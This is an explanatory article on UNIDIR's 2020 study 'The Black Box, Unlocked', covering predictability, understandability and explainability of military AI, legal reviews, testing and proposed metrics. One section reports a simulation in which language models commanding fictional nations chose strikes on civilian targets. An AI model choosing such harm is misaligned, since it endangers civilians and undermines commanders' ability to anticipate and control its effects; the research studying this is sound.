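# UNIDIR's "The Black Box, Unlocked" (2020): predictability and understandability in military AI

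## The report and the debate it entered

*The Black Box, Unlocked: Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* is a study of two properties that governments commonly demand of military AI systems: that people can anticipate what a system will do, and that they can understand why it does it. Arthur Holland Michel wrote it as an associate researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which published it in Geneva on 22 September 2020. He had earlier founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College and written *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), a book about aerial surveillance.

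The study covers military AI of every kind, but it bears most directly on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats also use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. According to UNIDIR's publications catalogue, Holland Michel examined what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable and understandable, and what part these two properties play when a military develops, uses and assesses such a system. He also examined how much of each property a given use requires and how to ensure that a system reaches that level.

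### UNIDIR and the expert group in Geneva

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that depends on voluntary contributions. It has linked researchers and governments since 1980 and has worked on autonomy in weapons since 2013. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, count fifteen in-depth studies on that subject. According to a note in their paper, its views are "the sole responsibility of the individual authors" and need not reflect those of the United Nations, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. UNIDIR reports of this kind do not state UN policy, and the recommendations in *The Black Box, Unlocked* are one researcher's proposals and are not binding on governments.

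The study's most obvious readers were the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and UNIDIR published it on 22 September 2020, the second day of the group's five-day session. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through a series of protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the treaty agreed in 2013 to take up the subject of autonomy, held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. All parties may take part, and so may other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations.

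The parties take decisions by consensus, which gives each government a veto over procedure as well as substance. Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, reported that the group could not hold a formal session in the early summer of 2021 because Russia refused any meeting that was not fully in person, so participants consulted informally online. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons, but it had not agreed on what to do next. Some governments wanted a binding treaty, others wanted a political declaration or further talks on existing law, and some wanted no new measures. A government that opposes a ban can still accept that weapons ought to be predictable, which may help explain how often the word came up.

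### How a learned system becomes a black box

Older automated weapons follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as firing at any incoming object with a certain speed and heading. An engineer who wants to know why such a weapon fired can look for the rule. In machine learning, engineers instead start with a general mathematical model, commonly a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. They feed it examples, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. After enough examples, the network labels missile launchers correctly, even though nobody has written down what one looks like. What it has learned about launchers lies in the combined effect of all its parameters.

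*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes Holland Michel's description of a black box as a system for which "we know the inputs and outputs but can't see the ..." that connects them. The metaphor can be slightly misleading, because the owners of a neural network can print out every parameter, but a person cannot read those numbers as a reason for the output.

This opacity prevents engineers from checking the software in the usual way. They can work out from ordinary code how it will behave, and for critical functions they sometimes prove that behaviour mathematically. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) noted that no such proofs were possible for machine learning systems and that techniques for interpreting their learned logic were crude. Engineers must therefore rely on testing, which covers only a sample of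 the situations a system could encounter. For example, if most of the training pictures of missile launchers show them parked on sand, the network may have learned to respond to the sand. It would then fail to recognise a launcher in a snowfield, but test pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

Later work has not solved the problem. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) still states that a small change to a deep neural network's input can produce a chaotic change in its output, and that nobody can test such a network under all conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also lists the black-box nature of AI among the risks of military use.

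### What the law requires people to foresee

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the ones that matter most here, in a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced jointly with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm:

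- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only against combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm disproportionate.

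A commander must be able to roughly predict what a weapon will do in order to weigh expected harm against expected advantage and to limit the weapon's effects. Autonomy makes this harder because the surroundings trigger the weapon, so whoever activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Boulanin and colleagues count the attack as beginning at activation, since from that moment anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger. The user therefore has to make these judgements in advance, on assumptions that may stop being true. For example, enemy soldiers may leave a house, which then stops being a lawful target, or civilians may approach a house that is still a lawful target.

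This is true even of a weapon with fixed if-then rules. Machine learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon itself will function, which is greatest when the weapon keeps adapting after activation. Boulanin and colleagues report that such systems have been described as "unpredictable by design".

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, also obliges parties to conduct a legal review of a new weapon before anyone uses it, to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Reviewers rely on test results, and so assume that the weapon will behave in the field as it did in testing. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own rules. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as it then stood, allowed officials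 to seek a waiver of the testing and verification requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not of the legal review. The same work cites a Pentagon study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Lawyers might therefore have to judge a weapon with little evidence of how it would behave.

### Predictability as a test, 2016 to 2020

The ethicist Wendell Wallach had raised the issue of predictability with the CCW's parties in April 2016. Engineers traditionally judged weapons by their reliability, which they could establish through testing and field experience. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) argued that this standard was no longer enough for machines with growing autonomy and a capacity to learn. He proposed calling a weapon predictable if it behaves as anticipated and produces the intended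 result within the limits of the tasks it was designed for. Predictability in this sense is a matter of degree and could in theory be expressed as a probability.

Wallach then brought in risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by the size of its consequences. If two weapons are equally likely to misbehave, one that can launch a ballistic missile is far more dangerous than one that carries a machine gun. On probability, he held that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act in ways nobody foresaw, and that only exhaustive testing could show when. Every repair or new feature requires another round of tests, and a system that keeps learning changes faster than anyone can retest it.

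Wallach concluded that governments should adopt a broad prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions, and that it must cover autonomous submarines able to launch nuclear warheads. His argument is persuasive about the direction of the risk but much less so about its size, because he put no figure on *p* for any weapon. He accepted that states might tolerate different levels of unpredictability, and his test set no threshold.

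Wallach also took part in an expert meeting that UNIDIR convened the same month, and the institute's 2016 paper on accidents drew on that discussion. For its theory, the paper relied mainly on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part affects the next with no slack between them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could work. UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to also be complex and tightly coupled, with opaque learned components making hidden interactions more likely. It doubted that a human supervisor would be enough to prevent accidents. Extra safeguards might not help either, since each one adds complexity.

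This was reasoning by analogy, because few if any weapons of the kind yet existed. The paper also notes a complication in the demand for predictability: a commander may not want friendly weapons to act too predictably, because an enemy who can anticipate them can counter them. The law calls for the user to foresee what a weapon will do, but a call for "predictable" weapons does not specify that they must be predictable to the user.

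The International Committee of the Red Cross gave the most careful definitions in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the GGE. The paper separated reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task; in the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome. A landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because the person who lays it knows how it works but not who will step on it.

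The ICRC argued that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because their environment triggers them, and that those using machine learning are unpredictable in the narrow sense too. Limits on the task, area and duration of use can make the consequences easier to foresee, but the ICRC doubted that anyone could use such weapons lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

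Boulanin and colleagues, writing in June 2020, shifted the discussion from the weapon towards the people controlling it. Some experts at the workshop behind their report thought that better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user. Others held that the law requires human judgement about context and value however good the machine becomes. In practice, both groups accepted the same measures, which were to restrict the weapon's targets, area and running time, keep civilians out of its surroundings, and let a person supervise and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues argued that such measures can reduce unpredictability or at least compensate for it. If so, whether a weapon is predictable enough depends on how and where it is used as well as on its design. The same machine may be acceptable in an empty stretch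 of sea but unacceptable in a town. Their legal standard was that a user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack, but they did not specify how much certainty is reasonable.

### The gap that Holland Michel saw

By September 2020, the demand was familiar but loosely defined. Wallach's definition combined a weapon's behaviour with the result of that behaviour, while the ICRC distinguished the two. The ICRC's narrow sense of predictability, which meant knowing the process, is close to what other writers would call understanding the system. Understandability had received less attention. UNIDIR's paper on accidents treated it mainly as a technical problem of analysing what a network had learned, and the ICRC pointed to the lack of explanations, but neither settled how much an operator, a commander or a legal reviewer would need to understand.

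UNIDIR's *Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* (2020), the notice for an event during the GGE session, described wide agreement that autonomous systems in combat should do what their operators expect, for intelligible reasons. UNIDIR then asked what that means for a complex system. *Mystery Machines* (2020), its announcement of the study, described "significant ambiguity" about the terms "predictability" and "understandability", and too little clarity about their role in complying with existing law and how to measure and enforce an appropriate threshold. The complaint was fair. Definitions existed, but governments had not agreed on any of them, and a definition alone would not establish how predictable a particular weapon had to be.

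Holland Michel's first two chapters explain predictability and understandability, what affects each and how they are related, drawing much of their material from civilian AI. The third chapter examines both properties before, during and after a military system's use. The study then discusses what level of each is appropriate and the testing, training and standards that might achieve it, covers technical approaches to explainability, and ends with five avenues for action.

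## What the report means by predictable, understandable and explainable

### Three kinds of predictability

A government that asks for a predictable weapon could mean several things by it. Holland Michel distinguished three:

- Technical predictability: how far a system performs a task as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data.
- Operational predictability: how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions during a mission.
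- Predictability of effects: how far they can anticipate the outcome of using the system, given both the system and the circumstances of its use.

To explain why operational predictability is always limited, Holland Michel described a fully autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The philosopher Nathan Wood quotes the passage in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and behaves just as it did in tests, its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Holland Michel held that all autonomous systems have some of this unpredictability by design, because they have to deal with situations that their operators cannot anticipate. If the operators had a complete map of the tunnels, they could program the route and would hardly need autonomy.

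How well anyone can foresee the effects depends on both of the other kinds of predictability. Suppose an armed drone searches a district for radar transmitters, and in tests it recognised them almost every time. Its technical predictability is high, but the operators do not know which transmitter it will find first, or when. In open desert this hardly matters, because any strike would have much the same result. If some of the transmitters stand on the roofs of apartment blocks, the same drone could kill nobody or dozens of people. If its technical predictability is low, the commander cannot foresee the effects well in either place, because the drone may strike something that is not a transmitter.

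In 2019, the Red Cross distinguished knowledge of a weapon's process from knowledge of its outcome. Holland Michel's "predictability of effects" corresponds to knowledge of the outcome, but his "technical predictability" does not require knowledge of the process, because engineers can establish it by testing a system that nobody understands.

### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how rarely a system fails, which is separate from whether anyone can foresee its failures. For example, two hypothetical target detectors each examine 1,000 images and err on 10 of them, so both have an error rate of 1%. Detector A's errors all occur on the 50 images taken in fog, while detector B's follow no known pattern.

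Detector A is therefore wrong on 20% of foggy images and on none of the other 950. A commander can avoid most of its errors by grounding it in fog, but no such order would help with detector B. In a week of continuous fog, however, A would be a much worse choice than B. A's true error rate in clear weather may also be above zero. By a standard statistical rule, finding no errors in 950 images means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/950, or 0.3%, but only if the images in the field resemble those in the test.

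Detector B is predictable in aggregate. Its users can expect about ten errors in the next 1,000 similar images, but they cannot predict which images it will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers both levels, since it defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measures such as performance and safety, from a single query up to the whole field of AI. The overall error rate may be enough for a procurement office, but a commander has to judge each attack.

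A system can be predictable and still perform badly. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, measure predictability by how well people can say in advance what a system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. A detector that is wrong every time in fog would therefore count as highly predictable in fog.

### What makes a system harder to predict

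How predictable and understandable a system is depends partly on the machine and its task. An operator can learn the rule that an older missile-defence weapon follows, but a network that labels vehicles in video has no such rule. The operator also has more to anticipate when a task allows many choices, such as finding a route, than when it has only two possible outputs.

The environment matters at least as much. UNIDIR (2021) warned in its summary of *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's next study for the institute, that autonomous systems will not always perform in the real world as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

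Crashes of self-driving cars suggest that engineers are poor at listing in advance the ways in which a learned system will fail, even on public roads, where hardly anyone is trying to deceive it. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) divides such crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. A further 33% followed unexpected actions by others, 10% came from missed detections and 7% from planning mistakes. According to Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, developers had anticipated only the last two groups, which made up 17% of the crashes. These percentages do not show how often the cars crash.

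One of those crashes shows how a system can fail in an unusual sequence of events even if it handles each event adequately on its own. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her. It had no sensors that could detect a person underneath it, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

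As Wallach had pointed out, learning during use makes prediction even harder. A system that runs for longer or in more places is also harder to predict because it encounters more unusual situations. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of error on each image, the chance of at least one error in 100 images is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over a long deployment, the season, the terrain and the enemy's tactics may also change.

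Finally, the hidden interactions that UNIDIR described in its 2016 paper on accidents can occur between systems as well as within one. Spazian and colleagues, drawing partly on *The Black Box, Unlocked*, warn that these interactions can create feedback loops. The number of possible interactions grows quickly as systems are added. Ten drones form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, and testers cannot try every pair in every situation.

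### Understandability depends on who is looking

Holland Michel uses "understandability" to mean how well a particular person can understand a particular system. The same targeting software may be fairly clear to the engineer who trained it and unclear to the soldier who uses it. Understandability depends on the system's technical complexity and interface, and on the person's expertise, experience with the system, trust in it, and other demands on their attention.

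*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a later UNIDIR study, shows how these factors work in practice. It cites operators who had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution and lacked the training to do so. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Experience does not always help, because operators tend to carry over habits from older equipment and so may misread a new interface that looks familiar. People also find it hard to stay alert while supervising a machine, and even well-chosen, well-trained operators make more errors when they do it for long enough.

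Operators stop checking a system they trust too much and ignore correct warnings from one they trust too little. A better interface does not necessarily fix either problem. Puscas asks what an operator should do with a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator cannot tell from that number whether 87% is enough to fire, or what the other 13% might be.

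Understanding a system matters even when it is predictable, because its track record no longer applies once conditions move outside the range of the tests. Someone who knew that a network was recognising missile launchers partly by the sand around them would not rely on it in snow, however good its test scores. Investigators need understanding too. Spazian and colleagues, citing Holland Michel's study, note that after an attack people must work out why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated the effects. Predictability and understandability therefore address different dangers, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise lists unpredictable outputs separately from black-box decisions that obscure who is accountable.

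### What technical explanations can and cannot do

Explainability is a narrower idea. It is how far people can account for a system's outputs in terms that others can follow. Holland Michel's fifth chapter covers technical methods of explanation as one way to make systems understandable. Other writers use these terms less consistently. UNIDIR (2021), announcing a discussion at which he spoke, asked how to make AI "more predictable or explainable" and, a sentence or two later, what counts as sufficient "predictability and understandability".

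The meaning of "interpretability" isn't settled either. For Puscas, a system is interpretable if it gives a person enough information to predict its output, and explainability concerns its internal logic. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, links interpretability to operators' understanding of how a model works and why it makes its decisions, and explainability to a technical account of the same things. Two officials could therefore agree that a weapon must be "explainable" but have different requirements in mind.

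Most of these methods examine only a system's inputs and outputs. One popular method, LIME, slightly alters parts of a single input and records how the output changes. It then lists how much each feature contributed to the result. Engineers can also fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the black box's outputs. A surrogate such as a short decision tree can be read directly, though Marijan stresses that it only approximates the original. Such a tool may still reveal that a detector responds to sand, which is useful to know before deployment.

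Explanations can also mislead. Holland Michel's chapter discusses a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program marked the parts of a photograph of a dog that had counted towards each of two labels. The heat map for "Siberian husky" looked sensible, but the one for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably have concluded that the network had good reasons for its answer, although the map showed only which parts of the photograph mattered, not why they pointed to a husky. Holland Michel also warned, as Puscas notes, that some explanation tools could add to an operator's workload in intense combat.

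### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood goes further and argues that explainable AI matters much less for weapons than people suppose. The Red Cross and the US Department of Defense have both named explainability as a factor in developing and using these systems, but he replies that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on a radar's emissions, and a soldier who knows when it works and when it does not can use it responsibly. Cummings supports the premise by reporting that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still the older, rule-based kind.

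Wood argues that if a weapon does have an opaque AI and operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every object the weapon might meet, from every angle and in every light, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a human does supervise, a short explanation may leave out what matters and a full one takes too long. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the weapon to people who barely know it.

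Wood would rather have handlers, like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but its handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do but be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He also cites the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. He attributes this to a breakdown between the crew, their equipment and other units, which he thinks more explainable software would not have addressed.

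Much of this is compatible with Holland Michel's account. Wood refers readers to the fifth chapter for the problems with explanation tools, and a handler's familiarity with a dog is close to what Holland Michel counted as experience, one of the things that make a system understandable to a person. Wood also accepts that explanations help engineers before deployment and after a failure. They disagree about the operator during a mission, and there Wood has a good point about time pressure. His analogy is weaker, because a handler spends every day with one dog and sees at once when a guess was wrong, whereas a weapon's crew may see few real engagements, and a software update can change the weapon overnight. Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith and that the system does not learn during use, which leaves out two of the harder cases.

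Wood replies separately to the tunnel example. Nobody could say exactly what a human scout would do down there either, so he thinks the proper question is what the drone will do *given* a particular situation. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the example to argue against autonomy, but Holland Michel did not. He said that such unpredictability exists even when people can reasonably anticipate the outcomes. Wood's question also covers only part of what a commander needs to know. A commander who is certain that a weapon will fire at any radar, but does not know where the radars are, still cannot estimate the civilian harm.

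Others think users do need explanations. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, argue that military AI must remain explainable to the people who work with it. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, hold that the law of armed conflict depends on foreseeability, so a lack of transparency can violate that law. The legal point remains open. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) first asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

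### Do the terms still fit generative models?

Holland Michel wrote the report before chatbots came into wide use. A large language model generates text one piece at a time, usually with some random choice among the likely continuations, so it can give different answers to the same question. Cummings calls an AI system completely predictable if it always produces the same output for the same input. Generative models do badly by that measure. She places their use in weapons at the top of her scale of risk, although she recommends much stricter testing rather than a ban. She also says they cannot reason reliably, but her evidence comes largely from models of the GPT-4 generation and newer models have made it out of date, most obviously in mathematics.

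Her measure also differs from Holland Michel's. A trained image classifier can return the same label for the same picture every time, even though nobody can predict what label it will give a new one. Conversely, no one can predict a single throw of a die, but anyone can predict roughly how many sixes will come up in 6,000 throws. Developers can make a language model largely repeatable by having it always choose the most likely continuation, but slightly rewording the question may still produce a very different answer.

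Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put language models into a simulated air conflict. Six fictional nations, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions included 15 strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all since superseded, running 30 simulations per model, 10 in each of three regions. He gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

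| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Drinkall also acknowledges that the set-up probably influenced the results, since half of the available actions were strikes. The models were proposing moves in a game, and he had no human players for comparison.

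Drinkall calls the models' behaviour unpredictable, but most of his figures measure how often the models chose something terrible, which is closer to reliability. The results were quite regular in one respect, since the expected harm per strike was higher at the end than at the beginning for all three models. To measure predictability, he would have had to ask people to forecast what a model would do in the next simulation and count how often they were right.

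Technical predictability is the hardest of the three to apply to a language model. It presupposes a task with a test record, but users can give a language model almost any task in their own words, and a good record with one set of instructions may not carry over to another. Operational predictability fits better, though the unpredictability seems to come partly from a different source. The mapping drone was unpredictable because of what might be in the tunnels. GPT-4o chose civilian targets in only some simulations, although all of them began from the same crisis and differed only in region, which had no significant effect on civilian strikes. Some of that variation presumably came from the model's own randomness, which the interaction of six copies could then amplify.

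Militaries mainly want these models to suggest plans to commanders, so predicting the effects also requires predicting how the commander will respond. Drinkall warns that people under pressure tend to accept automated advice, and that language models are good at producing persuasive reasons for whatever they recommend. These reasons are easier to read than a heat map, but they may not describe how the model arrived at its recommendation.

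## How much is enough, and the five recommendations

### Before, during and after use

People need to predict and understand a military system for different purposes at different times. Before deployment, testers and lawyers have to establish whether results from the test range will hold in the field. According to Spazian and colleagues, who draw on *The Black Box, Unlocked* among other UNIDIR studies, a legal review of an autonomous weapon would have to do four things:

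- measure how the weapon performs in the functions and surroundings its users propose, and identify what could make it fail
- model the ways in which it could fail and the effects of those failures
- check that the training and testing surroundings closely match the intended ones and contain no harmful biases
- judge whether the people using the weapon could reliably anticipate problems or respond to them.

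Test scores help most with the first task. The second also requires understanding, because testers who do not know what a network responds to can only guess at failures they have not seen. Spazian and colleagues concluded that existing techniques were poorly suited to finding an autonomous system's weaknesses, estimating how likely those weaknesses were to matter, or quantifying the system's reliability.

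During a mission, the commander decides where and for how long to use the system, and an operator may supervise it. Marijan cites the US National Academies, which distinguish "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, an account of its reasoning afterwards. A crew with only seconds to act mostly needs display transparency. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to monitor the critical parts of the process without following every "neuron". Such monitoring can show that a system has skipped a step, but it may not show that it has learned the wrong thing about its targets.

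Marijan argues that an inquiry after an attack requires some explainability, because investigators must tell a malfunction from a human decision that may have been a war crime. They also need records of what the system sensed and did, so its designers have to plan for an inquiry long before the first mission.

### Why no single threshold fits

How predictable and understandable a military AI system must be depends on the stakes of the mission, the form of human control, the adversary and the environment, so Holland Michel did not set a minimum level for all systems. Marijan reads him as arguing that responsible use requires systems to be highly predictable and understandable, but "highly" still has to be defined for each weapon.

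Two imaginary weapons illustrate the difficulty. One is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Its crew switch it on for ten minutes in an area closed to civilian traffic, and it fires at anything within set limits of speed, height and heading. The other is a drone that spends six hours over a town, looking for truck-mounted rocket launchers. Suppose that the gun assesses 5 harmless objects, the drone assesses 2,000 harmless vehicles, and each error is independent of the others.

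If the gun wrongly fires at 1% of harmless objects, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If the drone wrongly attacks only 0.1% of harmless vehicles, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. To bring that down to 5%, the drone would have to wrongly attack no more than about one harmless vehicle in 40,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need around 120,000 trials without an error, using vehicles and streets that resemble those in the town.

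The two weapons also require different kinds of understanding. The gun's crew know its rule and can switch it off. Nobody checks the drone's individual attacks, so its commander must know before launch what the network takes for a rocket launcher, and whether a plumber's truck loaded with pipes would count. If it would, an enemy who finds out could load pipes onto other people's trucks to make the drone attack them. In airspace open to civilian traffic, the gun's crew would need far better evidence before switching it on, because a single error could destroy an airliner.

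Engineers can count errors and vehicles, but they have no accepted unit for how cluttered a town is, how inventive an enemy is or how well a commander understands a network. Spazian and colleagues therefore describe predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable.

### The five recommendations

Holland Michel ended the study with five proposals for policymakers, militaries and technical researchers:

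1. Adopt a common taxonomy and framing of predictability and understandability.
2. Explore what civilian initiatives have done about both.
3. Study the factors that determine the appropriate level of each.
4. Develop standard metrics for grading them.
5. Assess whether training and testing regimes can give people a robust understanding of AI and allow for its unpredictability.

A common taxonomy would require governments to agree on what each word commits them to. Marijan quotes Holland Michel's suggestion to use "understandability" as the broader and more neutral term. It covers technical explainability and interpretability as well as the person's capacity to understand, and does not imply that the machine has agency.

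Governments have not reached that agreement. Marijan found in January 2025 that they disagreed even on the broader term "transparency". Some used it to mean disclosing information about testing and performance, and others to mean that their own commanders could understand a system. The US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed by then, uses the narrower sense, that systems should be transparent to a state's own defence personnel, who should be able to audit them. Canada and Portugal lead a working group that is meant to turn this into shared practice, though mostly among like-minded states. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* reported in 2025 that the distinction between conventional autonomous weapons and modern AI-powered ones was poorly defined and absent from existing treaties. UNIDIR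 has worked on a related vocabulary since *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which Puscas set out a project to map the risks of military AI, from hacking to brittle algorithms. A list of risks may help diplomats describe their concerns, but it does not define "predictable".

### Borrowing from civilian work

The second proposal has probably had the most follow-up. At a workshop on military command and control, described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth recommended prediction sets, a technique from academic statistics for knowing when a black box is likely to be wrong. The system gives a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one, instead of a single label.

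In a simple version, engineers take 1,000 labelled pictures that were not used in training. They record the score the network gave to the correct label for each picture, then find the cut-off that 95% of those scores reach. For a new picture, the system lists every label that reaches the cut-off. "Rocket launcher" alone is a fairly confident answer, whereas "rocket launcher, fuel truck, bus" shows the operator that the network cannot distinguish between the three. The method does not require anyone to understand how the network works.

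But its guarantee is an average and holds only if the new pictures resemble the 1,000. If a tenth of the pictures are foggy, the sets could contain the right label 99% of the time in clear weather and only 59% of the time in fog, and still average 95%. An enemy can also make the new pictures differ from the 1,000 by painting or covering vehicles.

Militaries can borrow civilian procedures as well as mathematics. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by researchers at the Pentagon, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, draws on safety standards for medical devices and machinery. It points out that AI developers often ignore this literature and that much of it covers only direct physical harm to people. Civilian equipment is harder to transfer than civilian methods. Marijan warns that off-the-shelf technology like that used in Ukraine may reach the front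 without adequate testing for combat, and argues that military tests should be stricter than civilian ones because the harm could be much greater.

### Attempts to set a level

To carry out the third proposal, researchers would need a way to get from the circumstances of a mission to a required level of predictability. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapted one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They consider four things: the hazard (such as the weapon's payload and ability to learn), who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. From these, assessors estimate the severity and likelihood of harm and look up a rating:

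| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The approach supports Holland Michel's view that no single level suits every case, because a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable if its effects are negligible. But the hypothetical bands are far too wide for warfare. A 1% and a 19% chance of major harm both count as "low", and few commanders would treat them as the same risk. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as an alternative.

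"The Black Box, Unlocked" is more useful on how to handle ignorance. It proposes that assessors grade the evidence behind each likelihood as strong, medium or weak, and adjust the rating to match. A likelihood below 20% that rests on weak evidence could then count the same as one of 20–40% that rests on strong evidence. In the paper's own matrix, this would move a serious harm straight from negligible to high. A poorly understood weapon should get a low rating only if evidence supports it, so the jump is reasonable even though it may look abrupt.

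A rating does not settle how much risk people should accept. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (Iₓ × Wₓ) / (C_y × W_y)

Iₓ is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and C_y is the importance of the competing interest, such as national security. Wₓ and W_y are the abstract weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. If those weights are equal, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give W = 2, which favours protecting the principle. If the importance rises to 16, W falls to 0.25, and the weapon becomes easier to justify.

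The formula makes a trade-off explicit, which suits proportionality but not distinction, because attackers may not aim at civilians however important national security is. Blanchard and colleagues have not tried the method on a real weapon. They declined to assign numbers to the principles, arguing that no consensus exists and any figures could seem arbitrary. They left the final levels to an international forum whose membership would be hard to define.

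### The search for a metric

The fourth proposal is for standard metrics, which would let two laboratories test the same system and reach the same grade. Spazian and colleagues called this an open technical challenge in 2021. A metric for predictability would have to grade people's forecasts of a system's behaviour.

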